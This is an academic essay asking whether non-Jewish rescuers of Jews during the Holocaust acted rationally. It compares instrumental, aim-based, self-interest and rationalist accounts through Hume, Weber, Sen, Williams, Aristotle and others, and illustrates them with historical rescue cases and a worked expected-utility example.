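# Whether heroic rescue can be called reasonable: instrumental and non-instrumental accounts of moral action

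## Rescue under persecution and what it means to call it rational

During the Second World War, a small number of non-Jewish people in Germany and the countries it occupied hid Jews, fed them, forged papers for them or took them across borders. Many risked their own lives, and some also risked their families' lives. Their conduct is a hard case for theories of practical reason, the capacity to decide by reflection what to do. Nearly everyone admires what they did, but whether it was also reasonable is less clear. The answer depends on whether reason can judge only the means people choose or also their ends. In what follows, a rescuer is someone who helps persecuted people escape capture or death at serious personal risk, and a bystander is someone in a similar position who does not help.

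### What hiding someone involved

In September 1943, soon after German forces entered Rome, a Jewish doctor named Alfred Strom escaped a patrol and went to one of his patients, the publisher Donatello De Luigi. Strom asked him to take in his two children, a boy of four and a girl of nine months. De Luigi refused to separate them from their parents and sheltered the whole family, along with Strom's brother, the brother's wife and their two daughters. Israel National News' *Italian couple honored by Yad Vashem for saving eight Jews during Holocaust* (2026) reports that De Luigi and his wife Zelmira hid the eight in the basement of a rented villa until June 1944, in darkness and near-silence. The couple supplied food and arranged forged identity documents. Once, German soldiers came to see whether the villa would suit a senior officer, and all eight crowded into a wardrobe on the second floor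 until the soldiers decided the rooms were too small.

Elsewhere, hiding could last much longer. Yad Vashem's *Righteous among the Nations*, an entry by Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, describes bunkers in which people stayed for months or years and hardly saw the sun, while the rescuer shared out a few pieces of bread. Near Zabłudów in Poland, Bolesław and Władysława Pogorzelski, who had eight children, took in Szmul Garber after he fled the Białystok ghetto in November 1942. According to Polskie Radio's *Family of Polish couple who hid Jewish neighbor from Nazis* (2026), armed men once tried to force Bolesław to give Garber up, and the couple kept sheltering him after the war ended.

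The length of these episodes bears on whether rescue can be called rational. Someone who jumps into a river after a drowning child may have no time to think, so one might doubt that the act can be assessed as rational or irrational at all. Whatever moved the Pogorzelskis at the door in 1942, they then had years to think about the arrangement, and they had to keep it up day after day, knowing the danger.

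Rescuers also had to hide what they were doing from other people. Yad Vashem's *Paying the Ultimate Price* describes how they gave up their normal lives for a clandestine existence, in fear of neighbours and friends. Their fear was justified. Help inside Germany took place in homes and workplaces, and Yad Vashem concludes in its introduction to a volume on German rescuers that the authorities could learn of it only through denunciation.

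### Penalties and numbers

What a rescuer risked depended heavily on where they lived. In the General Government, a part of occupied Poland that Germany ran as a separate territory, Governor Hans Frank decreed the death penalty on 15 October 1941 for Jews who left the ghettos without permission and for anyone who knowingly sheltered them. In September 1942 the German authorities in Częstochowa put up a notice stating that giving or selling them food was also punishable by death. Actual punishments ranged from fines and beatings to camps and execution, and across Eastern Europe the Germans often killed the rescuer's whole household. Nobody knows exactly how many Poles were killed for helping Jews. POLIN Museum's *The title of Righteous Among the Nations* cites research that puts the executions at several hundred, with 341 victims identified by name; other estimates run to several thousand.

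German law, by contrast, did not mention helping Jews. Yad Vashem reports that the closest provision was a police decree of 24 October 1941, which threatened Germans who were openly friendly to Jews with up to three months in a concentration camp. In practice, a German helper might get a warning, a fine or a camp term, which could prove fatal. Prosecutors sometimes used other charges, such as corruption or listening to foreign radio. Germans who helped Jews in the occupied east could be punished much more severely. Alfred Rossner, who managed a uniform workshop in Bedzin, warned his Jewish workers of coming round-ups. The Gestapo arrested him in December 1943, and he was hanged a month later.

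Yad Vashem gives the title "Righteous Among the Nations" to non-Jews who risked their lives to save Jews. The latest exact count, from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Righteous Among the Nations*, is 28,707 people from 51 countries as of 1 January 2024. In July 2026 a member of the committee that oversees the award put the number at more than 29,000, although i24NEWS's *Yad Vashem honors a Dutch woman who saved a Jewish baby* still reported "more than 28,700" the following month. The figure understates the number of rescuers because most awards began with a request from a survivor, and when the person in hiding died, there was often nobody left to make one. In Berlin, for example, between 5,000 and 7,000 Jews went into hiding and only about a quarter survived, according to Yad Vashem's *Names and Numbers of Righteous Among the Nations*.

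The country table in Echoes & Reflections' *Yad Vashem Criteria for "Righteous Among the Nations"* (2026) lists 7,318 people from Poland, where the penalty for helping Jews was harsher, and 666 from Germany. This difference does not show that the threat of death failed to deter rescue. Some 3.3 million Jews lived in Poland before the war, while about 150,000 remained in Germany when the mass deportations began in October 1941, and the two countries differed in many other ways that affected who could help whom.

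The list has two biases that matter more here. It over-represents rescues that succeeded, so readers may think the odds were better than they looked at the time. It also selects for motive, since a candidate must have acted mainly from humanitarian motives and without making payment a condition. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum adds that hiding Jews to convert them, or taking in a child to adopt it, does not qualify. Because the committee excludes people who required payment, the list cannot show how often people hid Jews for money.

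### The puzzle

The difficulty about rescue fits into a short argument:

1. Rational people do not accept a grave risk without a return that makes up for it.
2. Rescuers accepted a grave risk without such a return.
3. So either rescuers were unreasonable, or it is false that rational people never accept a grave risk without a return.

If "return" means a gain for the agent, such as money, safety or a better life, De Luigi does not seem to have had one. He was helping his own doctor, so his is not the clearest case of helping strangers, but knowing Strom did not make the German inspection less dangerous. Payment complicates some other cases. The historian Israel Gutman has written that most of the Jews whom Poles sheltered paid for their own upkeep, but a contribution to the cost of food hardly compensates for the risk of execution.

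If "return" instead covers anything the agent wanted to bring about, then De Luigi got his return, because he wanted the Stroms to live and they did. On this reading, the claim about rescuers looks doubtful, while the claim about rational people looks safe.

Each reading rests on a theory of rationality. On the self-interest theory, an act is rational if it best serves the agent's own good over a whole life. On the aim-based theory, which philosophers often call Humean after David Hume, an act is rational if it best serves the agent's own desires or aims, selfish or not. People who call rescue admirable but irrational usually seem to assume something like the self-interest theory, whether or not they would defend it.

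Rationalists hold that reason itself can support moral action whatever the agent wants, so they deny that a rational person needs a benefit of either kind. On their view, the fact that a family will otherwise be murdered counts in favour of hiding them, and someone who acts on that fact is responding to a reason, even at grave risk and with nothing to gain.

### Instrumental, non-instrumental and value-rational

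These views disagree largely about ends. Instrumental rationality is the choice of means suited to ends that reason itself does not assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains that many philosophers have found it the least controversial part of practical reason because it requires no objective values for judging what people want. Hume gave this outlook its best-known slogan: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

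By this standard, the De Luigis acted sensibly in using forged papers to keep eight people alive and in swearing a twelve-year-old nephew to secrecy, though letting him visit at all was perhaps a lapse. The standard gives no grounds for calling them right or wrong to want the Stroms to live, and an informer who wanted a reward and chose the quickest way to earn it would also meet it.

The standard is also weaker than it looks because people can meet it by giving up their ends. If a bystander intends to save the family next door and knows that only forged papers will do it, but makes no move to get them, her intentions are incoherent. She can fix this equally well by finding a forger or by giving up the intention. Many philosophers accept this "wide-scope" reading of the instrumental principle because otherwise people could create reasons for themselves simply by adopting an end. For example,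 a man who decided to betray his neighbours would then have a reason to go to the police.

If people can be criticized for failing to take the means to their ends even when they do not care about being consistent, then the instrumental principle is itself a norm of reason that holds regardless of what anyone wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Jean Hampton. The point does not show that there are other such norms, let alone one about strangers in danger, but it makes them harder to dismiss solely because they would not depend on desire.

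Non-instrumental rationality is responding to reasons that hold whatever the agent wants, so one can judge ends as well as means. A reason in this sense is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, as distinct from a motive, which explains why somebody did it.

The German sociologist Max Weber drew a similar distinction in *Economy and Society*. He called action instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when the agent uses expectations about things and other people as means to calculated ends. He called it value-rational (*wertrational*) when it comes from a conscious belief that a form of conduct is worthwhile for its own sake, "independently of its prospects of success". He added that the more absolute the value becomes for the agent, the more irrational the action is from the instrumental point of view, because the agent pays less attention to consequences.

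Weber's concept of value rationality differs from the rationalist's answer because it classifies how people act without judging whether they act well. A fanatical persecutor who hunted Jews out of devotion to racial purity, even to his own detriment, would be value-rational in Weber's sense. A rationalist wants to say that the rescuer had good reason to act and the persecutor did not, which requires a standard for judging values themselves. The category also doesn't fit rescuers perfectly. The De Luigis may have thought that turning the Stroms away was out of the question, whatever the odds, but they still cared very much about success, and most of what they did for nine months was carefully calculated to achieve it.

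### Four questions about a rescuer

Arguments about whether rescue was rational often run together four questions:

- Why did the rescuer act?
- Was the act morally good?
- Was it rationally permissible, meaning that it was not irrational to do it?
- Was it rationally required, meaning that it would have been irrational not to do it?

De Luigi's nephew recalls him saying, "What I did had to be done". The remark could be a report of what moved him, a moral judgement, or a claim that no other course made sense, and these are easily confused. The nephew, who is now 95, takes it in the first way and says that simple humanity moved his uncle, not religious conviction. This is a relative's evidence about motive, given some eighty years later. Interview studies of rescuers have gathered much more evidence about motives, but none of it could settle by itself whether a motive was a good reason. A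 helper who took in a child in the hope of adopting it had the same strong reason to do so as anyone else, namely that the child would otherwise be killed, even if that was not what moved the helper.

Moral praise also leaves the questions about rationality open. The Jerusalem Post's *German president joins Yad Vashem event honoring women who rescued Jewish kids* reports that Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, called it "profoundly admirable" to risk one's life for another's when he hosted a ceremony for two rescuers in November 2026. Someone could agree with him and still think rescue is irrational.

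The difference between rationally permissible and rationally required rescue is clearest in the case of bystanders. If rescue was only permissible, De Luigi and a neighbour who kept his door shut may both have acted rationally. If it was required, the neighbour made a mistake in reasoning, in addition to any moral fault he may have committed. To defend the rescuer as reasonable, one needs to show only that rescue was permissible, though many rationalists have wanted the stronger claim that it was required.

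The discussion below uses "reasonable" and "rational" interchangeably to mean rationally permissible. Some philosophers distinguish the two words. John Rawls used "rational" for the effective pursuit of one's own ends and "reasonable" for a willingness to deal with others on fair terms. Calling the rescuer reasonable but not rational in Rawls's sense would leave open whether a person who has to choose between the two makes a mistake by choosing as De Luigi did. Whether an act is rational also depends on what the agent had grounds to believe at the time, so a couple who took every precaution when hiding someone did not act irrationally just because a neighbour betrayed them.

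The term "supererogatory" belongs to morality, not to the theory of rationality, and describes an act that is good or admirable but not a duty. This definition comes from UMass Boston's *Jones, chapter 9*, a set of teaching notes on a text about helpers and bystanders in the Holocaust. Jones holds that some acts of rescue were duties, which many people failed to perform, and that others went beyond duty. Whether an act was a duty depends partly on the danger, which varied with how firmly the Germans controlled the country, how harshly they punished helpers and how likely the neighbours were to inform. Offering someone a cellar to hide in might therefore have been a duty in one country but supererogatory in Poland. According to the notes, nobody can say precisely where a risk becomes too great for duty to demand it. They do not address the separate puzzle of how the reasons for an act can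 be strong enough to make it admirable and still leave a person free not to do it.

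## Rescue as a means to what the rescuer wants

The simplest defence of the rescuer accepts that reason can judge only means. Hiding someone is often a good way to keep them alive, so anyone who wants this enough, and has no better way to achieve it, acts rationally by hiding them. The aim-based theory generalises this into an account of rational action. It easily counts the rescuer as rational, but it also counts many other people as rational, whatever their aims.

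### From desires and beliefs to action

On this theory, the rational act is the one that would best serve the agent's wants taken together, given how much she wants each thing compared with the others and what she believes about her options. In decision theory and economics this has an exact form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as maximizing expected utility. For each option, one multiplies the value the agent places on each possible outcome by the probability she gives it, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. One want can outweigh another, as a wish that a neighbour survive might outweigh a wish for a quiet life, but nothing outside the agent's wants can count against all of them.

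The classic source is David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In the section "Of the influencing motives of the will", Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning discovers relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the total would not interest him if nothing he wanted depended on it. Hume concluded that reason cannot stop an action either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. When reason and passion seem to conflict, he thought, the conflict is really between two passions.

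Hume's second argument was that only ideas that represent things can be true or false, and a passion does not represent anything. Someone who is angry is simply in a certain state, as he is when thirsty. So a passion cannot contradict reason, and people can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not achieve his end. Even then, Hume added, the mistake lies in the judgement and not in the passion.

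People deciding whether to hide someone could be mistaken about the facts or about how to achieve what they wanted. A German might have turned a colleague away because he wrongly thought the law prescribed death for helping Jews. A couple might have hidden someone behind a partition that any search party would notice.

Hume thought that a preference involving neither mistake could not be contrary to reason, however extreme it was. He held that it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to "chuse my total ruin, to prevent the least uneasiness of an Indian" or of anyone else he had never met. A rescuer only risks ruin, and does so to prevent a murder, so if neither mistake is present, Hume's view permits that choice too.

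Hume clears the person who chooses ruin of irrationality but does not commend her, since he wrote that in such cases the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he may have been sceptical about every form of practical reason, including the instrumental one. Modern aim-based theorists usually go further and treat serving one's aims as a requirement. On their view, someone who wants the fugitive to live more than she wants to be safe is rationally required to rescue him, and she acts irrationally if she sends him away in a moment of panic.

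### Why this is not egoism

Under the aim-based theory, unselfish wants count as much as selfish ones. Hume listed benevolence among our natural instincts, along with love of life and kindness to children, and observed that people "often act knowingly against their interest". So someone who dies for a stranger may be fully reasonable under this theory if they wanted above all for the stranger to live. Whether rescue could also be good for the rescuer is a separate question.

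Hume also explained why benevolence might not look like a desire. He thought some passions are so calm that people notice them more by their effects than by any feeling, which makes them easy to mistake for conclusions of reason. He took strength of mind to be the tendency of calm passions to prevail over violent ones, such as the fear of immediate danger. A Humean can therefore agree that a rescuer who stays composed while soldiers search the house doesn't seem to be acting on emotion, and still hold that a desire moves her.

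Much of the confusion between the two theories comes from economics. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) begins with Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth meant this mainly for war and trade, and thought the typical person of his century was only an "impure egoist". Later economists kept the assumption in their models, and "rational" came to suggest "selfish", although a person can also choose good means to unselfish ends.

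### A worked example

Suppose a man on the run asks a couple who live alone to hide him. The numbers that follow are invented. If the couple turn him away, they are in no danger and he has a 0.1 chance of surviving. If they hide him, they estimate a 0.2 chance that the police will find him and kill them both, but hiding him raises his chance of surviving to 0.6, which already allows for discovery.

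Hiding him adds an expected 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 deaths for the couple and raises his chance of survival by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Let *w* be the weight they give his life when each of their own counts as 1. Hiding him is the better means to their aims if 0.5 × *w* is more than 0.4, that is, if *w* is more than 0.8.

So the couple have to care about the man nearly as much as they care about themselves. Another couple with the same beliefs who give his life a weight of 0.5 should turn him away. On the aim-based theory, both couples are rational, and there is no further question about which weight is right.

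The threshold is sensitive to the danger, because a higher chance of discovery makes hiding both riskier for the couple and less useful to the man. If discovery always means his death as well, his 0.6 chance is the product of a 0.8 chance of avoiding discovery and a 0.75 chance of surviving if he does. With the 0.75 held fixed, the sums come out like this:

| Chance of discovery | Expected loss of the couple's lives | Gain in the man's chance of survival | Weight his life must exceed |
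|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.425 | 1.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.29 |

The required weight passes 1 when the chance of discovery is about 0.24. Above that, even a couple who count the man's life as equal to their own would serve their aims better by refusing. If the couple could hide eight people, as the De Luigis did, at no more danger than one, a weight of just over 0.1 for each would be enough, though eight people are harder to conceal. Children in the house would add to the possible loss.

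The example simplifies by treating the couple as a single agent, leaving out every downside except death, and assuming that expected value is the right way to deal with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports doubts about that last assumption. On a view it associates with Lara Buchak, rational people may attach extra importance to avoiding the worst outcomes, so a couple with a weight of 0.9 might rationally refuse. The encyclopedia also cites Michael Bratman's point that rational people treat their earlier plans as more or less settled and do not try to recalculate the best option in every situation. This seems right for hiding someone, which could go on for years, since a couple would hardly be more rational if they reconsidered whenever a patrol went by.

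### Reading the weights off the choice

The example began with known weights. With real people we have to infer them, and the obvious evidence is what they did. Since the couple hid the man and the neighbours turned him away, we would conclude that the couple gave his life a weight above 0.8 and the neighbours gave it a lower one. But if we infer weights this way, everyone turns out to have served their own aims, and calling the rescuer rational does not distinguish her from the neighbours or the informer down the street.

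Sen found the same procedure in economics, where it is called revealed preference. An economist who sees someone choose one thing and reject another infers a preference for the first, then defines the person's utility as a number that represents such preferences. As long as the choices are consistent, the person will appear to be maximizing utility "in this enchanted world of definitions", whether he is an egoist or what Sen called a "raving altruist". Sen called the theory "remarkably mute" because it explains behaviour by preferences that are themselves defined by behaviour. He pointed out that Joseph Butler was already attacking this manoeuvre in his sermons of 1726.

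Sen conceded that the theory retains some content, since it still rules out inconsistency. If a couple hide one man on Monday and turn away another in the same position on Tuesday, no fixed set of weights can account for both choices. In practice, inconsistency is hard to prove, because the couple's preferences may have changed overnight. Consistency also does not distinguish rescuers from informers, since an informer who hands over every fugitive he finds is consistent too.

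Triviality is a more serious problem for philosophers than for economists who only want to predict what people will buy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the word "ought" has no force if nobody could fail to do what they rationally ought to do. Defenders of the aim-based approach generally accept this. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, argues for instrumental rationality but says that an account of reasons must avoid the "automatic vindication" of every decision. Sobel notes that many such theorists therefore look to what agents would want if they were much better informed, which means that people can miss what they have reason to do.

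The more direct remedy is to estimate the weights from evidence other than the choice in question. Sen recommends using introspection and discussion alongside observed choices at the end of *Rational Fools*, in a passage that *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes. One could look at what the couple said about the man before they decided, at the risks they had taken for other people, or at whether they would have paid to send him somewhere safer. This makes the theory substantive again, even if such evidence fixes the weights only roughly, but some rescuers may then fail the test. If everything known about a couple suggests a weight of about 0.6, hiding the man gains 0.3 and loses 0.4 by their own standards, so on the aim-based theory they have made a mistake.

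### Sen on commitment

Many people will feel that such a couple need not have made a mistake, and Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment suggests why. Sen calls it sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if it does not make you feel worse but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sympathy makes your own welfare depend on other people's, while commitment, in Sen's phrase, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

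Sen said that action based on sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, since the agent feels pleasure at others' pleasure and pain at their pain. This would be a harsh description of a woman who took in a child because she could not bear to think of it in the forest. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, shows that acting from sympathy need not mean aiming to improve one's own welfare. A person can expect to feel better after helping without helping for that purpose. Peacock concludes that a choice counts as commitment because of the reason that motivates it, not because of how the agent expects to fare. If so, the fact that a rescuer slept better afterwards does not show that she acted from sympathy alone.

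Commitment in this first sense is a problem for the self-interest theory but not for the aim-based theory, which never required people to aim at their own welfare. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, distinguishes commitment that departs from pursuing one's own welfare from commitment that departs from pursuing one's own goals. Sen later made a stronger claim by defending the second kind. In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, he holds that recognizing other people's goals may be part of rational thought, even when it takes someone beyond their own already unselfish goals. The couple with a weight of 0.6 could be an example, because they act on the man's goal of surviving although their own ranking of the outcomes favours safety.

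An aim-based theorist will answer that the couple must have had another aim, such as not being people who shut the door on him. If this aim has a value *v* to them, hiding him is the better choice when 0.5 × *w* + *v* is more than 0.4. With *w* at 0.6, *v* must be more than 0.1. The value *v* is not multiplied by any chance of success, because the couple achieve this aim by opening the door, whatever happens afterwards. The theory can therefore include what Weber called value rationality.

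The answer is good if we have independent evidence that the couple cared about this, such as their having said for years that one does not turn people away. But if the only reason to believe they had this extra aim is that the calculation doesn't favor the rescue without it, the answer repeats the revealed-preference trick. There may be no general way to settle which description fits, and real cases probably include some of each.

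### The bystander who does not care

The instrumental theory can find fault with some bystanders. One may have been unconcerned because he falsely believed that the deportation trains were taking his neighbours to ordinary work. Another may have wanted to help more than he wanted to be safe, but lost his nerve. A third may have wished that he cared more about strangers than he did. Sen wanted a theory of choice to cover such wishes by ranking preference rankings themselves. Someone who enjoys lamb, for example, can wish to like vegetarian food more. Sobel similarly suggests widening instrumental rationality to cover people who fail to adopt the ends they recommend to themselves.

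That leaves the bystander who knows what is happening, has no such wish and does not care. His *w* is zero, so any danger is too much, and on the aim-based theory he makes no mistake in reasoning. Some theorists adjust people's desires before applying the theory, for instance by setting aside those that depend on false beliefs. One could set aside callous desires too, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, this abandons the Humean framework, because it judges ends by a standard that does not come from the agent.

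In *The Trouble with Moral Decision-Making*, Shlozberg develops ideas of Hannah Arendt's and concludes from the same limitation that a moral choice cannot be a rational one. On this account, rationality only finds means, so it can never alert anyone that something is morally wrong. In Shlozberg's example of a family seeking shelter from the Nazis, the decision to take them in must come from elsewhere and must ignore consequences, even if discovery is likely and would kill everyone. Shlozberg doubts that people can really shut out the thought of their own death. The conclusion also follows only if rationality is nothing more than calculation, which rationalists deny.

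### Williams's defence

Bernard Williams thought the verdict on the indifferent bystander was acceptable. In *Internal and external reasons* he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motivations he already has. Williams defined these motivations broadly, to include loyalties, emotional reactions, habits of evaluation and unselfish projects as well as ordinary desires. But a false belief does not give someone a reason. If a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, he has no reason to mix it with tonic, even though he thinks he does.

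Deliberation, too, includes more than finding means. People also weigh conflicting concerns and imagine what something would be like, and doing either can create or remove a desire. So people can have reasons they do not know about. A bystander who has never pictured what will happen to the family next door has a reason to help if picturing it would move him, even if he says he doesn't care. Other reasons may still outweigh it.

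Williams illustrated the person whom no deliberation would move with Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, but his family would not withdraw the claim if they learned this. They are asserting what Williams called an external reason, one that holds whatever the agent's motivations. Most readers will side with Owen, which helps Williams's argument. They may feel differently if the reluctant person is a bystander and the supposed reason is a child's life.

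Williams's argument does not depend on the example. He argued that a reason must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to explain an action. An external reason holds even when the person is unmoved, so it cannot explain an action by itself. At most, coming to believe in it could give him a new motivation, but so might a stirring speech, and the defender of external reasons needs the motivation to come from correct deliberation. Williams could not see how such deliberation could start except from a motivation the person already had, which would make the reason internal.

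Williams thought we lose very little by giving up external reasons. On his view, we can still call the bystander cruel or selfish, or say that things would be better if he were different, but we cannot add that he is irrational, an accusation Williams called "bluff". Williams didn't think unselfish motivations were irrational either, so his view doesn't make the rescuer irrational for being unselfish. This position is attractive because "irrational" is not obviously a worse criticism than "callous" of a man who watches a family being taken away, and it may be less accurate.

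Still, the problem for Williams's account is more serious than he allowed. When a mother at the door says that the police will kill her son, she is offering a fact as a reason to let him in. If nothing the householder cares about could lead him to respond to that fact, then on Williams's account she is wrong to think it is a reason for him.

### Where deliberation has to start

The strongest objection is to Williams's assumption that sound deliberation must begin from an existing motivation. Externalists, who reject his view, can agree that a reason must be able to move someone who reflects on it properly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, they compare reasons for action with reasons for belief. Someone who reads reliable reports of mass shootings can come to believe them without first wanting to, because he only needs a general capacity to respond to evidence. Externalists ask why people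 could not have a similar capacity to respond to reasons for action. A householder who grasped the boy's danger might then acquire a wholly new concern for him.

Williams anticipated something like this and replied that it only postpones the problem. We need to know what someone believes about his reasons before we ask how that belief could move him, and Williams could find no content for it except that rational deliberation would motivate him. An externalist can reject that account of the belief. The householder comes to believe that the boy's danger counts in favour of opening the door, which is a belief about the boy's situation, not about the householder's psychology. Williams also admitted that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion, which makes it harder for him to insist that the householder's change of heart could not have been reasoning.

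The objection shows only that Williams has not ruled out external reasons. Rationalists still need a separate argument that such reasons exist and that a stranger's danger is one of them.

Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, goes further than most externalists and denies that having an end gives anyone a reason to pursue it. He holds that reasons come from the value of what one might do. If the invented couple hide the man but lose interest in him some months later, his weight might fall from 0.9 to 0.3. On the aim-based theory, it would then be rational to send him away, provided the odds had not changed and they could do so safely. On Raz's view, their reason for hiding him was never that they wanted him to live, and it is still as strong as it was on the first night.

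## Whether rescue can serve the rescuer's own good

Under the self-interest theory, unlike the aim-based theory, whether a rescue was reasonable depends on how good it was for the rescuer over her whole life. The fact that she wants something doesn't count unless getting it would be good for her. It also doesn't matter when the good comes, so someone who ruins her old age for a pleasant summer acts irrationally even if she doesn't care about her old age.

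On this theory, what is rational depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. Philosophers usually say it is pleasure, getting what one wants, or having goods such as health, knowledge and friendship that are worth having whether one wants them or not. Hiding a stranger risks decades of pleasure, satisfied desires or friendship that the rescuer could keep safe by turning him away. So on all three views, hiding him seems rational only if the rescuer gets something that makes up for the danger.

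### Guilt and satisfaction

A bystander who stays safe may have to live with not having attempted a rescue, so perhaps staying safe is also bad for him in some way. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, considers the same idea about giving to charity. If someone would feel so guilty about not giving that she would end up worse off, then giving is no loss to her overall. Heathwood denies that her giving is literally a sacrifice, though she may still deserve praise for it.

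Avoiding guilt makes rescue better for the rescuer only if the guilt would be very bad. The invented couple face a 0.2 chance of discovery and death. If each has forty more years to live, all equally good, each gives up an average of 0.2 × 40 = 8 good years by hiding the man. Refusing is worse for them only if guilt would take away more than that from each of them. Guilt that lasted all forty years would have to remove more than a fifth of the value of every year, and guilt that faded after ten would have to remove more than four-fifths of the value of those ten. The real threshold is higher, because the calculation leaves out the strain of hiding someone and the guilt the couple might feel if he died anyway.

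The argument is stronger when the danger is small. At a 0.02 chance of death, the expected loss is less than ten months of life, and ordinary remorse could easily outweigh it. The argument is also stronger for old rescuers, who have fewer years to lose.

Even when the guilt of refusing would be worse for the couple than the risk of helping, avoiding guilt seems the wrong kind of reason to help. If a doctor could give them a harmless drug that prevented remorse, the self-interest theory implies that they should turn the man away and take the drug. People also usually feel guilty because they believe they have done wrong. If that belief is false, they would do better to drop it. If it is true, they had a reason to help that did not depend on how they would feel afterwards, and the self-interest theory leaves that reason out.

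Some rescuers found lasting satisfaction in what they had done. Badhwar, in *Altruism Versus Self-Interest* (1993), quotes a rescuer named Irene, who hid Jews while she was a slave labourer in a German army camp. When a major found out, she had to become his mistress to keep him quiet. Decades later she said, "the older I get, the more I feel I am very rich", because the people she had saved now had children. Her testimony shows that rescue can enrich the rescuer's life even when she suffers terribly for it. But only rescuers who survived could give such testimony, and someone deciding whether to attempt a rescue also has to consider the risk of being killed.

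### Taking the noble share

On Aristotle's account in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, people who die for others gain something better than relief from guilt. Book IX, chapter 8 discusses whether people should love themselves most. Aristotle says "self-lover" is normally an insult because most people who favour themselves grab money, honours and bodily pleasures. But a person who is always keen to act justly claims something better for himself, and nobody would blame him for it.

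Aristotle therefore says that the good person will give up money and honours for his friends and his country, and will die for them if necessary. In return he gains the *kalon*, which translators render as the noble or the fine. He prefers "a brief and great joy" to a tame and lasting one, and would rather live nobly for one year than in an ordinary way for many. If he gives a friend money, he gains nobility, which is a greater good than the money the friend receives. He may even let his friend do a noble deed in his place, since causing the friend to do it may be nobler than doing it himself.

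Aristotle is talking about friends and fellow citizens, so a defender of rescuers has to extend his argument to strangers. The argument also raises a doubt about motive. Pangle (2009), in *Self-Love and Noble Sacrifice*, reads the chapter as the culmination of an argument that a person's best friend is himself. If so, the man who dies for his friend may be thinking mainly about his own nobility.

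The suspicion is unfair if an act is noble only when the agent does it for the other person's sake. Someone who smuggled a child out of a ghetto purely to become noble would then fail to become so. But there must then be a good reason to save the child apart from the nobility of doing so. Dying to retrieve a hat is not noble, because a hat is not worth dying for. Nobility may be a further benefit to someone who already has good reason to act, but it cannot be the whole reason.

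John McDowell made a stronger claim than Aristotle, whose good man gives up something valuable for something better. In *The Role of Eudaimonia in Aristotle's Ethics* (1980), he argued that people who have really taken virtue to heart understand benefit and loss in such a way that nothing they could get by flouting virtue counts as a genuine advantage, and nothing they give up for its sake counts as a genuine loss, however desirable it may be by other standards. Alfred Archer has also argued that some heroic acts involve no sacrifice.

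The Stoic doctrine that virtue is the whole of human good is hard to believe. The Germans hanged Alfred Rossner after he had warned his Jewish workers of round-ups. He lost the rest of his life, and it is hard to see why being a good man would make that no loss to him. Aristotle would also have thought it a loss. He observes in Book III that death will pain a brave man more the better and happier he is, because his life is most worth living and he knows he is losing the greatest goods. *Glaucon's Question Reconsidered* quotes his remark in Book I that nobody would call a virtuous man happy in the midst of the worst misfortunes, except to defend a thesis at all costs. The essay rejects the Stoic doctrine but still maintains that being good is in some way good for the person.

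McDowell thought that only people who already value virtue would see losses and benefits this way, so he was not trying to convince egoists. A self-interest theorist could accept his account and conclude that rescue was rational, but only after deciding on other grounds that virtue called for it. Self-interest would then no longer be an independent test of whether virtue is reasonable.

### Affirming who one is

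Badhwar looks to the rescuers' characters to explain how rescue served their own interests. She disagrees with the many moral philosophers, from Kant and Mill to Rawls and Nagel, who have treated concern for one's own interests as having no moral worth in itself. She argues that rescuers were altruistic, because they helped people for those people's sake, and that they also acted from an interest in affirming who they were.

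Badhwar borrows Harry Frankfurt's term "wanton" for someone who does not care which desires move him. Other people have attitudes to their own dispositions and an interest in affirming or changing them. Rescuers who saw themselves as bound to other human beings would have gone against something central to themselves by refusing to help. Magda Trocmé, who sheltered refugees in the French village of Le Chambon, said that she did not look for people to help but never closed her door to anyone who came. She called this "a way of handling myself".

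The same interest helps to explain why some rescuers tried to help even when they expected to fail, since a rescuer who failed would still have stood by her principles. Badhwar thinks that standing by their principles was a major goal of such rescuers, though not the most important one. She limits her claim to those who acted spontaneously and felt they had no choice, and allows that others may have judged rescue to be against their interest and gone ahead anyway.

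Badhwar's argument is convincing about motives, because one act can express both concern for others and concern for oneself. But the act may still not have been best for the rescuer. It was best only if becoming someone who had refused would have been worse for her than dying, or than risking death at the odds she faced. Some rescuers may have seen it that way, but people who betray their principles often adapt and live contentedly. A committed Nazi also affirmed who he was when he denounced his neighbours, so we need a further standard for which characters are worth affirming.

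In *Reasons for Altruism*, Schmidtz gives a self-interested reason for becoming a person who cares about others. People who care only about themselves have little to live for, and caring about others gives them more. They gain this only if they come to care about others for those people's sake, and not as a means to a richer life. In ordinary times they are better off for caring, though they take on a small risk that they will one day find what they care about worth dying for. Schmidtz cites Gregory Kavka's point that accepting a risk of death can be rational even when accepting certain death would not be.

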